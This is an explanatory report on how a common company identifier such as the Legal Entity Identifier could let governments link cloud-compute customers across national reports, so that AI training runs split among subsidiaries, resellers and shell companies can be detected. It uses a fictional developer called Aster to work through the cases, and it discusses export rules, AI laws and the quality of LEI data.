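# Common entity identifiers for linking compute customers across national reports

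## Why pooled compute reports need a way to recognise the same customer

Developers of large AI models rent much of their computing power from cloud companies, and governments have begun to ask those companies who their biggest customers are. A common entity identifier is a code, such as a company registration number, that officials can use to recognise the same customer in different countries' reports. It matters most when a developer buys through several companies in several countries, because each purchase may look like it came from a separate, fairly small customer.

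### Training runs, compute and cloud accounts

A training run is the process that sets a model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds to an input. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) use the term for any process that optimises those numbers, including fine-tuning a model that already works.

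The size of a training run is its compute, the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps on decimal numbers. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, can do 989 trillion of them a second in 16-bit format. At that speed, one H100 does about 3.6 × 10^18 FLOP in an hour, so a run of 10^26 FLOP needs about 28 million chip-hours, or 10,000 chips for nearly four months. Real runs are slower. Scher and colleagues assume half the rated speed when they price training runs, which doubles the chip-hours needed.

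Most developers do not own that many chips, so they rent them from a compute provider, which builds the data centres and charges by the chip-hour. Customers usually arrange orders this large with a sales team well in advance, so a provider knows when it has a very large customer, but it knows less about what that customer is doing. According to *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024), billing and basic technical data are probably enough to tell whether a big job is training and how much compute it used, but a provider cannot check details such as which data went into the model without access to the customer's code and data.

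In a know-your-customer (KYC) check, a business verifies who a client is before serving them. Banks do this under money-laundering law. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed that the US government require the same of compute providers, but only for customers near the top of the range of compute use. Each customer's file would list its name, proof of incorporation, registered address, directors, beneficial owners (the people who ultimately own or control it) and a "unique identifier", such as a tax number. Providers would keep a running total of chip-hours and raise a warning at, for example, 50% and 80% of the threshold.

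Compute thresholds usually apply to a training run, because the run produces the model and more compute has tended to produce a more capable one. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites two laws that use such thresholds, the EU AI Act and US Executive Order 14110 of 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. Some newer proposals instead count all the compute that one customer buys. A provider cannot measure either quantity if the developer also buys compute elsewhere. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) gives this as the main weakness of providers' billing records, since each provider's records cover only its own sales and leave out machines that a developer owns.

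The compute a customer buys also differs from the compute that goes into one run. Egan and Heim estimate that a developer's total use, including trial runs and refinements, could be two to four times the compute of the training itself. A total above the threshold is therefore a good reason to ask the customer questions, but it does not prove that a reportable run took place.

### One entity acting as many customers

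US banks have to report cash dealings of more than $10,000 in a day, and some customers avoided this by spreading their money over several accounts or days, a practice known as structuring. Egan and Heim use this example to warn that a developer could split one large project into pieces that each stay under the compute threshold. They would make every provider responsible for spotting "a single entity acting as multiple customers", and they suspect that providers' existing fraud controls already do some of this.

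That covers several accounts at one company. For purchases spread over competing companies, Egan and Heim suggest that providers share information, though they see US antitrust law and customers' privacy as obstacles. To protect privacy, they point to private set intersection, a cryptographic method by which two parties learn which entries their lists have in common and nothing else. The suggestion is sensible, but it assumes that providers already identify the same customer in the same way. If two providers list one developer under different company names and tax numbers, the method will find no match.

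They were also fairly relaxed about customers just under the threshold. They expected most customers to use either far less compute than the threshold or far more, in which case a warning at 50% would catch nearly everyone who mattered. That seems right for customers with nothing to hide, but someone splitting a run on purpose can make each piece small enough to stay below the warning level.

Splitting has since become easier. Chips that train one model together have to exchange their results, so a large run used to need a single, tightly networked site. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) describes training methods that need far less of this traffic and notes that INTELLECT-1, a model trained over the open internet, synchronised its machines only once every 38 minutes. A provider might still notice how much data a customer exchanges and with which addresses, but a careful developer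 could mask the pattern, and detecting a split run is hard anyway without information from other providers. According to the paper, nobody knows how likely such an attempt is.

Much less work has been done on identifying customers. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) repeats that a customer turned away by one provider can spread its work over other providers or jurisdictions, and for monitoring it refers back to Egan and Heim's running totals. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) goes further by proposing audits of the cumulative FLOP that cloud providers allocate to "each customer or entity". It acknowledges that these audits would probably need a platform for providers to share information, like those banks use against fraud. Its account of the audits does not explain how two members of the platform would establish that they were looking at the same entity.

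### Proposals to pool the reports

No international body pools reports on compute customers today. Governments are still only discussing whether to set up an institution with a much vaguer brief. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which the President of Finland published in September with leaders of other countries, asks UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards and enable verification. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) listed the signatories the next day, and the list did not include the United States or China, where most frontier development happens.

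The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published in full on Government.nl, followed on 9 November, backed by nine national leaders and nine companies. Its signatories promise a shared repository of evaluation results and better exchange of information about serious incidents. As for a more permanent arrangement, they recognise the value of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". The declaration does not mention compute customers. Microsoft is the only one of the largest cloud companies to have signed it. Any pool of customer reports would depend heavily on records from Amazon and Google, which did not sign.

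The researchers Egan and Heim have already gone further by calling for an intergovernmental organisation for compute controls. Their model is the Financial Action Task Force, which sets the anti-money-laundering standards that countries write into their own law. The Egmont Group, which they also mention, is a closer parallel to pooling because 166 national financial intelligence units share information through it.

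The most detailed plans of 2025 are two draft treaties. In the version by Scher and colleagues, a Coalition Technical Body would receive advance notice of every training run above 10^22 FLOP, and runs above 10^24 would be illegal. The draft has an open-ended list of what each notice must include, which names the training code, the training data and an estimate of the FLOP, but not an identifier for the organisation behind the run. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a companion text to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives similar duties to a new International Superintelligence Agency. It asks for unique identifiers for chips rather than organisations. Every 90 days, each country would update a register of its large clusters with the location, type, quantity and serial numbers of the chips.

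Tracking chips makes sense for treaties of that kind. Both drafts put every cluster above the equivalent of 16 H100s under international monitoring, and if inspectors can see what each chip is doing, it matters less who rented it. Countries that only exchanged their providers' reports would have no inspectors on site and would have to rely mostly on customer records.

Three other proposals are closer to that weaker arrangement. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) would have governments or an international regulator impose customer checks above a compute threshold, with usage logs tied to "unique user identities". Its description of the checks does not say what would make an identity unique across providers, let alone across countries. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) discusses having providers report how much compute each developer uses, which requires them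 to know who the developer is. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, would instead have developers disclose how they use their compute and outside auditors check those disclosures. This avoids the matching problem for capacity the developer admits to having. Lifland says the obvious attack on such regimes in general is to do the forbidden work on compute that nobody is effectively monitoring. An account in another company's name would be a good way to do that.

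Industry has not filled the gap either. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) compares the positions of five companies. Of these, Microsoft comes closest, with a 2023 blueprint that combined know-your-customer duties for cloud companies with advance notice of large training runs.

None of these plans, in its provisions on reports or customer checks, settles on an identifier that would work across borders. Egan and Heim's tax number is the most concrete suggestion, but they meant it for a scheme in one country. Each tax authority issues its own numbers, so a developer with subsidiaries in three countries will ordinarily have three unrelated numbers. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the US export rule on remote access to chips that took effect on 19 November 2026 takes into account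 where a customer's "ultimate parent company" has its headquarters. However, this is a licensing rule and does not pool any information.

### The Aster example

The companies and figures in this example are all fictional. A developer called Aster plans a training run of 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, and any run of 10^26 FLOP or more must be reported. Aster buys the compute through four companies, from providers in three countries.

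| Customer name in the record | Address in the record | Who the customer is | Reporting country | Compute (10^25 FLOP) | Share of threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aster Cloud Operations | Its own office | Aster's subsidiary | A | 4.5 | 45% |
| Kestrin Hosting | Kestrin's head office | A reseller, which buys capacity and sells it on | B | 3.5 | 35% |
| Lowmere Fourteen | A company-formation agent | A shell company, with no business of its own | C | 2.5 | 25% |
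| Vantrel Models | The partner firm's premises | A joint venture between Aster and a partner | B | 1.5 | 15% |
| **Total** | | | | **12.0** | **120%** |

The third column is there for the reader's benefit. The officials who receive the reports do not have it.

For simplicity, the example assumes that all of the compute goes into the same run and that the reseller's record covers only what it bought for Aster. It also assumes that the law makes providers report large customers well before those customers reach 10^26 FLOP. If providers reported only at that threshold, none of the four records would exist. Egan and Heim's early warning would not help, because the largest purchase is 45% of the threshold and the first warning comes at 50%.

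No country can find this run from its own records, however carefully it checks them. Country B has two of the four buyers, and if it worked out that Kestrin and Vantrel were buying for the same developer, it would get to 5.0, half the threshold. Country A sees 4.5 and country C sees 2.5. Only the pooled reports contain enough compute to reach the threshold, and an analyst still has to link the right ones. The subsidiary, the reseller and the shell company together come to 10.5, so an analyst could miss the joint venture and still find the run. Missing any one of the other three would leave the total below the threshold, at 9.5 without the shell company, 8.5 without the reseller or 7.5 without the subsidiary.

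Now suppose the analyst has only names and addresses. The word "Aster" occurs in one of the four records, so a program that looks for similar names has nothing to match it with. If the program is set loosely enough to find a match anyway, it will probably pick an unrelated company called Astera or Astor. The addresses are worse, because one of them is misleading. Lowmere Fourteen's address belongs to a formation agent, a business that registers companies, so hundreds of unrelated companies may share it. An analyst who treated a common address as a sign of a common owner would group them all together. Kestrin's address leads to Kestrin, and Vantrel's leads to the partner. The four records can have no name or address in common even when every entry is accurate and each provider has checked its customer properly.

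The facts that would connect them are held in different places. Aster's group accounts should list the subsidiary. Kestrin knows whom it sold to. Whoever instructed the formation agent to set up Lowmere Fourteen may or may not appear in an ownership register. Vantrel poses a different problem. Even after reading the whole joint-venture agreement, an analyst would still have to decide whether its 1.5 belongs to Aster, to the partner or to both, which depends on the legal test for who counts as one developer.

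## Who counts as one developer

Officials can use a company code to tell that two records refer to the same company. They also need a rule for which companies count as one developer before they can add up that developer's compute.

At least four units could count as one developer. The narrowest is the contracting legal entity, the company named on the cloud contract. The second is the corporate group, a parent company with all its subsidiaries. The third is a set of companies under common control, which may share no parent company. The same person makes the final decisions in all of them, perhaps by owning them privately or having the power to appoint their boards. The fourth is the group of people who direct the training run by deciding what to train, on which data and on whose machines. This group may not match any of the other three, because it can work through several unrelated companies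 or be one team inside a very large one.

The fourth unit is the one that matters for a split training run, but it is the hardest to check. A cloud contract names the legal entity, and group accounts list subsidiaries. But common control can rest on a private agreement, and no public register records who directs a training run.

The choice of unit makes a large difference to Aster, whose four purchases add up to 12.0 × 10^25 FLOP. Suppose officials know all the facts. Aster's founder holds most of the shares in its parent company and personally owns the shell company, Lowmere Fourteen. Kestrin, the reseller, sold its capacity to Aster's parent company. The totals then depend on the unit and on whether the law treats a reseller's purchase as the client's.

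| Unit | Aster's largest total if Kestrin's purchase stays with Kestrin (10^25 FLOP) | Aster's largest total if it counts as the client's (10^25 FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Contracting legal entity | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Corporate group | 4.5 | 8.0 |
| Companies under common control | 7.0 | 10.5 |
| People who direct the run | 12.0 | 12.0 |

The second and third rows leave out Vantrel, the joint venture, because Aster owns only half of it. Officials who counted by corporate group would get at most 8.0 and conclude, correctly under their own rule, that Aster had nothing to report. Counting by common control reaches the threshold of 10.0 only if the law also assigns compute bought through the reseller to the end customer.

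### The ultimate parent in US export rules

US export controls on AI chips use the corporate group as the unit. Since November 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs the controls, has required licences for advanced chips going to companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. BIS gives the example of a cloud provider with its headquarters in China and its premises elsewhere.

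Some companies doubted that the license requirement for advanced chips still applied after BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce a newer regulation, the AI Diffusion Rule. According to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements* (2026), BIS confirmed in guidance of 31 May 2026 that the requirement still applies and covers subsidiaries wherever they operate.

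According to Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS decided in 2009 that the export rules did not cover providing computing capacity through the cloud, and confirmed this in 2014. A Chinese developer could therefore rent chips abroad that no one could ship to it without a licence.

The interim final rule of November 2026 narrows that gap by applying the parent test to renters. Under BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an exporter needs a licence if it knows the chips will go into a data centre that provides "a significant volume of computing power" to such companies. A data centre that starts serving them later also needs a licence, and one that was already serving them when the rule came out has 90 days to get one. The parent test can also help customers. The rule adds a licence requirement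 for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts companies with a US headquarters or a US ultimate parent, subject to reporting conditions.

This is of limited help with pooled reports. The licence test depends on which country the ultimate parent is in, so a provider could apply it correctly and still record two subsidiaries of one parent as unrelated customers. In practice, the provider would usually have to identify the parent to learn its country, and it would make sense to record the name. The rule's summary gives no shareholding threshold for treating one company as another's parent. It does call for data centres, foundries and chip exporters to check customers for "direct or indirect ownership or control" by persons in the listed countries, which sounds more like common control than a corporate group.

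The rule defines a significant volume as a total processing performance (TPP) of more than 12,000,000. TPP measures capacity and is roughly a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the limit is about 760 H100s. Running at half their rated speed for a year, they would do about 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, less than the smallest of Aster's purchases.

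The rule adds up this capacity by site. Morrison Foerster explain that the limit applies to a single data centre or to "linked data centers", facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. The rule is less clear about whether each customer at a site has its own limit or all the restricted customers there share one. Its preamble refers to compute for "an entity" in one place and for "companies" in another. Wiley Rein's summary uses the singular and Morrison Foerster's uses the plural. Morrison Foerster also suggest that operators with several sites consider separating the compute that serves restricted customers from the rest, which fits a shared limit better. They list the aggregation method among the points industry should consider raising before comments close on 19 January 2027.

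On either reading, a customer that rents at several unlinked sites starts from zero at each. Eleven sites just under the limit could supply Aster's whole run within a year, again at half speed. Spreading a run over eleven sites arguably links them, since the links may be digital. But if the customer connected competing providers' sites itself, the providers may all be unaware of the connection.

The AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS never enforced and has now formally rescinded, had an exception that counted by recipient. Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking* describes an allowance of 26,900,000 TPP per calendar year for "any individual ultimate consignee", with no limit on the number of shipments. That is about 1,700 H100s. Counting by recipient is closer to what pooled reports need, because the total includes a customer's shipments from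 every supplier. It still requires a definition of the recipient, because a group with five subsidiaries would have five allowances if each subsidiary counted separately.

The suspended Affiliates Rule has the most exact ownership test. BIS keeps lists of companies that need a licence to receive US goods, and a listed company can try to avoid the restriction by buying through an unlisted subsidiary. The rule, published on 30 September 2025, extends the restrictions to any company in which listed parties together own 50 percent or more. It applied for about six weeks before BIS suspended it for a year, and BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) extends the suspension to 10 January 2027.

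A percentage is easier to apply than a word like "control", but easier to get around. A listed company could own 49 percent of a business and run it as it liked while staying below the ownership threshold. The Affiliates Rule adds up the stakes of several owners but not the purchases of those owners and their affiliates, because a restriction can pass from one company to another without anyone calculating total purchases.

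### Affiliates and providers in AI laws

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, groups companies together only to measure their revenue. It defines an affiliate as a person "controlling, controlled by, or under common control with" another, directly or through intermediaries, which is close to the third unit. A frontier developer is a person who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. It counts as a large frontier developer, and has additional duties, if it and its affiliates had combined revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

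The compute threshold is in the definition of a frontier developer, and that definition does not mention affiliates. This may do little harm in a law aimed mainly at companies that release models under their own names. But sister companies that split a run could argue that no single "person" used enough compute. A compute-reporting law could prevent this by applying the affiliate wording to compute as well.

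The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, puts its duties on the "provider". For general-purpose models, this is the person or body that develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name or trademark. Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, when a consortium develops a model, the provider is usually the coordinator but sometimes the consortium itself.

This test is practical once a model is on sale, because somebody's name is on it. It is much less useful for cloud records from the middle of a training run, when there is no product yet, and a developer that uses its model only internally may never put one on the market. The Act requires developers to give notice within two weeks once it becomes known that a model will pass 10^25 FLOP, but pooled reports are supposed to help with developers who don't give notice.

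Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, come closer to the fourth unit. They define the developer as the entity that creates the model and add that one developer "can encompass multiple legal entities in formal partnership". They explain that companies collaborating on a single model could otherwise use their separate legal identities as a loophole. They would also count what a developer buys from outside suppliers or outsources to partners.

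Casper and colleagues' definition also covers companies that divide the work by stage. They would normally leave out the compute used to make models that anyone can download for free. One company could then train a model halfway and release it openly, and its partner could finish training it and count only the second half. To prevent this, they suggest still counting the compute for any model that the same developer released shortly before the project began, for example within six months. Since partners count as one developer, the first half would be counted too.

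Something similar can happen when a developer uses an existing model to teach a new one. Casper and colleagues give the example of DeepSeek-V3, whose reported cost of under $6 million left out the cost of developing its teacher, DeepSeek-R1. If different companies had trained the two models, the customer record for DeepSeek-V3's developer would not have shown the compute used to develop DeepSeek-R1.

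The weak point in Casper and colleagues' definition is the word "formal". They acknowledge that the definition stops staged splitting only where the companies have a contractual agreement, and they leave crowdsourced and federated projects to more detailed standards. That is reasonable for accounting rules that developers apply to themselves, but people who want to hide a run will avoid signing such an agreement, or at least keep it secret. For pooled reports, a better test would be whether the companies knowingly worked on the same run, although officials would then need evidence other than a contract.

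### Four hard cases

Suppose Aster and its partner each own half of Vantrel. Counting by legal entity lists Vantrel separately with its 1.5, and neither parent appears. Counting by corporate group gives the same result if a parent must own a majority, since neither does. If 50 percent is enough, as in the Affiliates Rule, Vantrel belongs to both groups. Adding its 1.5 to each parent's total is then defensible, as long as nobody adds the two totals together. Under common control, the answer depends on whether a half-owner who can block decisions "controls" the venture, and SB 53 sets no percentage for control.

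The worse mistake is to merge every company connected by a chain of links. Vantrel is linked to both Aster and the partner, so a program that does this will treat Aster and the partner as one developer. If the partner has bought 5.0 for a model of its own, the merged total is 11.0 (4.5 from Aster's subsidiary, 1.5 from Vantrel and 5.0 from the partner). That is over the threshold, but it combines two unrelated projects. Counting by who directs the run avoids this, because Vantrel's compute goes into Aster's run and the partner's does not. If the parents had set up Vantrel to train a model for both of them, that model would be a third project, and officials would have to count whatever compute either parent contributed to it.

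Suppose an investor owns 20 percent of a young AI company and pays for all its compute. The first two units leave her out, which is right if she only wants a return on her money. It is wrong if she finances three such companies, each of which buys 4.0, and has them all work on one run to her specification. Together they buy 12.0, but no majority owner links them. A common-control test would link them only if her funding gave her control, for instance because she could stop paying whenever she disliked the training plan.

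Treating every investment as control would group far too many companies together. Amazon and Google have both invested in Anthropic, so a rule that merged investors with the companies they fund would count three competitors as one developer. Casper and colleagues propose a separate threshold on cost, which is useful where spending is easier to audit than compute, but someone would still have to decide whose costs to add up. A common investor is a good reason to ask who directs the work, but not a sufficient reason to merge the records.

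When a contractor trains models for clients, the first three units all wrongly attribute the compute to the contractor, which signs the cloud contracts. If the contractor trains three unrelated models of 4.0 each, it looks like one developer with 12.0, which is a false alarm. A client that buys 7.0 itself and has the contractor do another 4.0 of the same run appears with only 7.0, so officials miss a run of 11.0.

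The EU definition handles contracted-out training better than the others, because a company that has a model developed and then markets it is the provider. SB 53's wording could fit either the contractor that trained the model or the client that started the project. The US remote-access rule covers compute provided "to or for" a company, directly or indirectly, so a client with a Chinese parent should not be able to avoid the rule by using a contractor. But the data centre operator can apply the rule only if it knows about the client, and the contractor, like a reseller, may be the only one who can tell it.

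Even the fourth unit can be hard to apply when a client sets only a budget and a target and leaves every technical decision to the contractor. Officials would do best to count the compute as the client's and record the contractor as the operator, because the client's other purchases may well belong to the same run, while the contractor's other jobs are separate runs.

The last case is a company that is sold halfway through a run of 12.0. The narrowest unit, the legal entity, works surprisingly well here. If the buyer acquires the shares, the legal entity stays the same and all 12.0 remain under its name. Counting by the corporate group at the time of each compute purchase assigns 6.0 to the seller and 6.0 to the buyer, so neither total shows the full run. Counting by today's group assigns all 12.0 to the buyer. This captures the full run, but it also attributes to the buyer compute that it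 never ordered, and adds it to the compute its other subsidiaries are using for training. Counting by common control also depends on which date is used, even though the people who direct the run may not have changed.

If the buyer takes over only the half-trained model and the cloud contracts, tracking the developer by legal entity fails too. A new company appears in the records with 6.0, and neither its name nor its number links it to the old one.

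The sale of a customer can also change a provider's legal position, even if the provider does nothing new. Morrison Foerster note that the remote-access rule covers changes in use after the original export. If a Chinese company took over an existing customer that used more than the limit, the data centre would probably need a licence to continue serving it. The data centre would therefore have to keep checking who owns its customers after they sign.

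If a pool files compute under developers' names, its operators have to decide who counts as one developer before they can store any records, and have to rewrite the files whenever a company changes hands. It would be better to file each purchase under the legal entity that signed for it, and to store the parent, the controller and the client as separate links with start and end dates. Each country could then use the same data to count by whichever unit its own law uses. Officials would still have to investigate who directed a run, but they could add what they found as another link. This only works if each legal entity has a code that identifies the same company in every country's report.

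## The Legal Entity Identifier and other company numbers

When Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008, many banks and regulators around the world could not quickly find out how much they stood to lose. Lehman traded through many subsidiaries. Each country had its own company codes, and none covered financial firms everywhere, so a regulator could see the trades reported at home but could not reliably add them to the trades that other regulators saw. Financial regulators introduced the Legal Entity Identifier (LEI) to address this problem. Pooled compute reports would have much the same problem.

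The Legal Entity Identifier (LEI) is a 20-character code, defined in the international standard ISO 17442, that identifies one legal entity worldwide. The G20 governments backed it in 2011, and the first codes were issued in 2012. Companies mostly get an LEI because they need one to trade in regulated financial markets, so companies that don't trade in those markets are less likely to have one.

### Who runs the system

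The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation for the G20, set up the Regulatory Oversight Committee in November 2012. Regulators and other public authorities from more than 50 countries are members or observers. The committee oversees the Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation (GLEIF), a non-profit that the Board founded in June 2014. GLEIF accredits the organisations that issue the codes, which include Bloomberg, the London Stock Exchange and the French statistics office. There were 40 of these issuers in August 2026.

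In a joint rule in the Federal Register (2026), nine US financial agencies made the LEI their common standard for identifying companies. Some commenters had objected that a code with an annual fee is not really open, and that American firms would be paying a foreign body. The agencies replied that companies pay to register, but anyone can download, copy and republish the whole database for free, and that issuers may charge only enough to cover their costs. For a pool of compute reports, free access to the data matters most, because officials can look up a code without signing a contract, and two countries that distrust each other can use the same list without either of them owning it.

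### The 20 characters

The LEI of the British Broadcasting Corporation (BBC) is 5493000IBP32UQZ0KL24. According to the oversight committee's website, LEI ROC, the first four characters identify the issuer that first assigned the code, which keeps two issuers from assigning the same code by accident. Characters 5 and 6 are zeros, characters 7 to 18 are specific to the company, and the last two are check digits. The prefix does not show who manages the record today, because a company can move to another issuer and keep its code. In codes from before 30 November 2012, the prefix does not identify the issuer.

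The code contains no information about the company's name, country or owner, so it doesn't have to change when the company is renamed or gets a new parent.

The check digits come from a method called MOD 97-10, which belongs to another standard, ISO/IEC 7064. For the BBC it works like this:

1. Take the first 18 characters, 5493000IBP32UQZ0KL.
2. Replace each letter with a number, from A = 10 to Z = 35. I becomes 18, B becomes 11, P becomes 25 and so on, which gives 54930001811253230263502021.
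3. Put two zeros at the end and find the remainder after dividing by 97.
4. Subtract that remainder from 98.

The number is too long for most calculators, but it can be divided one piece at a time by writing each remainder in front of the next piece.

| Next piece of the number | With the last remainder in front | Remainder after dividing by 97 |
|---|---|---|
| 549300018 | 549300018 | 76 |
| 1125323 | 761125323 | 79 |
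| 0263502 | 790263502 | 40 |
| 02100 | 4002100 | 74 |

The last remainder is 74, and 98 − 74 = 24, which matches the end of the BBC's code. To test a finished code, a computer converts all 20 characters in the same way and divides by 97, which must leave a remainder of 1.

Because 97 is prime, mistyping one digit or swapping two neighbouring digits always changes the remainder. If a clerk typed 23 instead of the 32 in the middle of the BBC's code, the remainder would be 60. A random code passes the check about one time in 97.

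The check digits catch typing errors but not deliberate misuse, because anyone can work out correct digits for an invented code or copy the BBC's code from the public database onto a cloud contract. A provider therefore has to look the code up and then confirm that the customer is the company it identifies. GLEIF has a cryptographic version of the LEI for that second step.

### From application to published record

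A company applies to an accredited issuer and gives its legal name, registered and head-office addresses, legal form, the business register that lists it and its number there. It must also answer questions about its parent companies.

The issuer checks the details a company submits against public sources. If they match, the record counts as "fully corroborated". If they do not, or if the applicant is an entity such as a fund or trust that need not file with a local register, GLEIF classes the record as "entity-supplied only". According to GLEIF's *Global LEI System Business Report* (2026), 87.9% of basic records were fully corroborated in the second quarter of 2026.

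The issuer can also check whether the company already has an LEI. *Transforming Data into Opportunities* (Manolova, 2026) describes GLEIF's tool for this. The tool first tidies up punctuation and spacing, then compares the code, the name of the register and the registration number with existing records. To find near matches, it also turns selected fields into vector embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are similar for similar entries. Finally, it scores the candidates on details such as legal name, legal form, address, jurisdiction and date of creation. The search includes applications that other issuers are still processing, so a company should not be able to get two LEIs by applying to two issuers at once. The older version relied mainly on similar names.

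If everything is in order, the issuer publishes the record with the status "issued". This can take from a few hours to a few weeks. The US agencies estimate that registration costs about $50 to $100, and that each yearly renewal costs the same. Some commenters on their rule worried about the burden on small organisations, but that objection seems weak for customers that rent millions of chip-hours.

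At each renewal, the company confirms or corrects its details and the issuer checks them again. If the company does not renew on time, the record becomes "lapsed". "Retired" means the legal entity has stopped operating, and "merged" means another entity has absorbed it. GLEIF keeps retired codes in the database, which would help officials who investigate a training run after the buyer has closed down.

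### How complete and how current the records are

GLEIF counted just over 3.1 million active LEIs at the end of June 2026. An LEI is "active" if the company still operates, even if nobody has renewed its record. Only 62% of LEIs were in good standing, and the overall renewal rate was 57.1%. GLEIF's *Global LEI Data Quality Report* (2026) for August lists 3,157,150 active entities and 1,195,418 lapsed LEIs, so more than a third of the records are overdue for renewal.

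The rates vary widely between countries. Japan's renewal rate was 89.8% and India's 78.5%, while China, with about 101,000 active LEIs, had a non-renewal rate of 97.8%. LEI Worldwide, a company in the LEI business, calculated from GLEIF's April 2026 statistics that 60% of the LEIs of operating American entities had lapsed, against 15% in India. It attributes India's lower rate to the country's central bank, which ties LEIs to ongoing banking obligations. Companies apparently renew when they are required to. The lapses are a problem for compute reports because most frontier developers are in the United States or China.

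Most companies have no LEI. The UK has more than five million registered companies but only about 224,000 LEIs, some of which belong to funds and other bodies that are not companies. Many of the companies without one are small businesses with no reason to trade derivatives, but a new subsidiary set up to rent chips has no reason to trade them either. A pool that relied on LEIs would have to require large customers to get them.

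Duplicates are a much smaller problem. Manolova puts potential duplicates at less than 0.2% of all records. In August 2026, 6,483 of 3,416,672 records (0.19%) were marked as duplicates, and issuers marked only 17 new ones in a month when they assigned 26,468 new LEIs. These figures cover only the duplicates that somebody noticed, and nobody knows how many others there are. Still, the true rate could be several times higher without doing much harm to a pool. A developer that wants two LEIs can get them without deceiving an issuer by forming a second company, which is entitled to its own.

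GLEIF also publishes a data quality score, which averaged 99.99 in August. The score offers only limited reassurance, because its "currency" component was also 99.99 in a database with 1.2 million lapsed records. It evidently measures whether records follow the system's rules, and a lapsed record can do so if it is correctly labelled as lapsed.

The procedure for corrections is more useful. Anyone can challenge a record, outside the usual dealings between a company and its issuer. In August, issuers closed 3,990 challenges after an average of five days and changed the record in 2,750 of them. An official in one country who found an error could get it corrected for everyone.

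### What a lapsed record still proves

People in the industry differ on whether to call a lapsed LEI invalid. LEIReg, a German issuer, says that a lapsed record must be renewed before its status "becomes valid again". But Stephan Wolf, then GLEIF's chief executive, says in WatersTechnology's *Lapsed LEIs* that lapsed LEIs are not invalid. Under a draft definition on Suomi.fi, a Finnish government site, a lapsed LEI is overdue for renewal but still works as an identifier. The US agencies also write that an LEI can identify an entity after its renewal date has passed.

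Wolf is right when the purpose is matching records. Issuers do not reuse an old code for a new company, so if the same lapsed LEI appears in two countries' reports, both refer to the same company. The LEI record also still shows what the issuer found when it last checked.

It does not prove that the company still exists or still has the same name, address or parent. The documentation of *gleif_entities*, a data set for the programming language R, defines a lapsed registration as one whose renewal date has passed and whose holder is "not known by public sources to have ceased operation". A company could close without its issuer hearing about it.

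Suppose Aster's subsidiary, Aster Cloud Operations, lets its LEI lapse and then changes its name halfway through the training run. Country A's report lists purchases of 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP under the old name, and country B's lists 2.0 × 10^25 under the new one. Both reports contain the same LEI, so an analyst can add the purchases to get 4.5 × 10^25 FLOP. A program that discarded lapsed LEIs would be left with two unrelated names. It makes more sense to accept the lapsed LEI for matching and check the company's other details in its home register, using the registration number in the LEI record.

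A pool could still require a current record when a customer opens a large account, so that the details are checked while the provider can refuse the business.

### Rival numbers

Commenters on the US joint rule suggested several other identifiers, including tax numbers, the Securities and Exchange Commission's (SEC) filer numbers and Delaware's company file numbers. The agencies decided that the LEI best met the law's requirements, which included being nonproprietary and available under an open licence. A compute pool has slightly different needs, because it has to recognise companies across borders, including those that may never have dealt with a financial regulator.

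The most obvious alternative is the number a company gets when it first registers. Registers in two countries can easily assign the same number, so another international standard, ISO 8000-116, adds a prefix for the jurisdiction and the register. In US-DE.BER:3031657, for example, the prefix identifies Delaware's business register. The company does not have to apply for anything or pay an extra fee, and the number comes from the authority that created the company.

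A company can have more than one register number. A Delaware company that does business in California also registers there and gets a California number, so everyone has to agree to use the number from the home register. A company also gets a new number if it moves its registration to another country or, in Germany, moves its seat to another court's district. Some registers are free to search, while others charge or restrict what outsiders can see.

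The European Unique Identifier (EUID) is built in a similar way, from a country code, a register code and the company's local number. It connects the business registers of the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, and companies get one automatically. It would suit a European pool very well, but American and Chinese parent companies do not have one.

Dun & Bradstreet, an American business-data company, has assigned nine-digit D-U-N-S numbers since the 1960s and covers hundreds of millions of businesses, far more than the LEI. But it assigns the numbers to business locations, so one legal entity can have several. The database is also proprietary, so a country that joined the pool would need Dun & Bradstreet's permission to share the data with the others.

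The US government used D-U-N-S numbers for its contractors and grant recipients until April 2022, when it switched to its own 12-character Unique Entity ID. The ID is free, and foreign organisations can get one. But most holders want to do business with the US government, and China seems unlikely to ask its cloud customers to register on an American procurement website.

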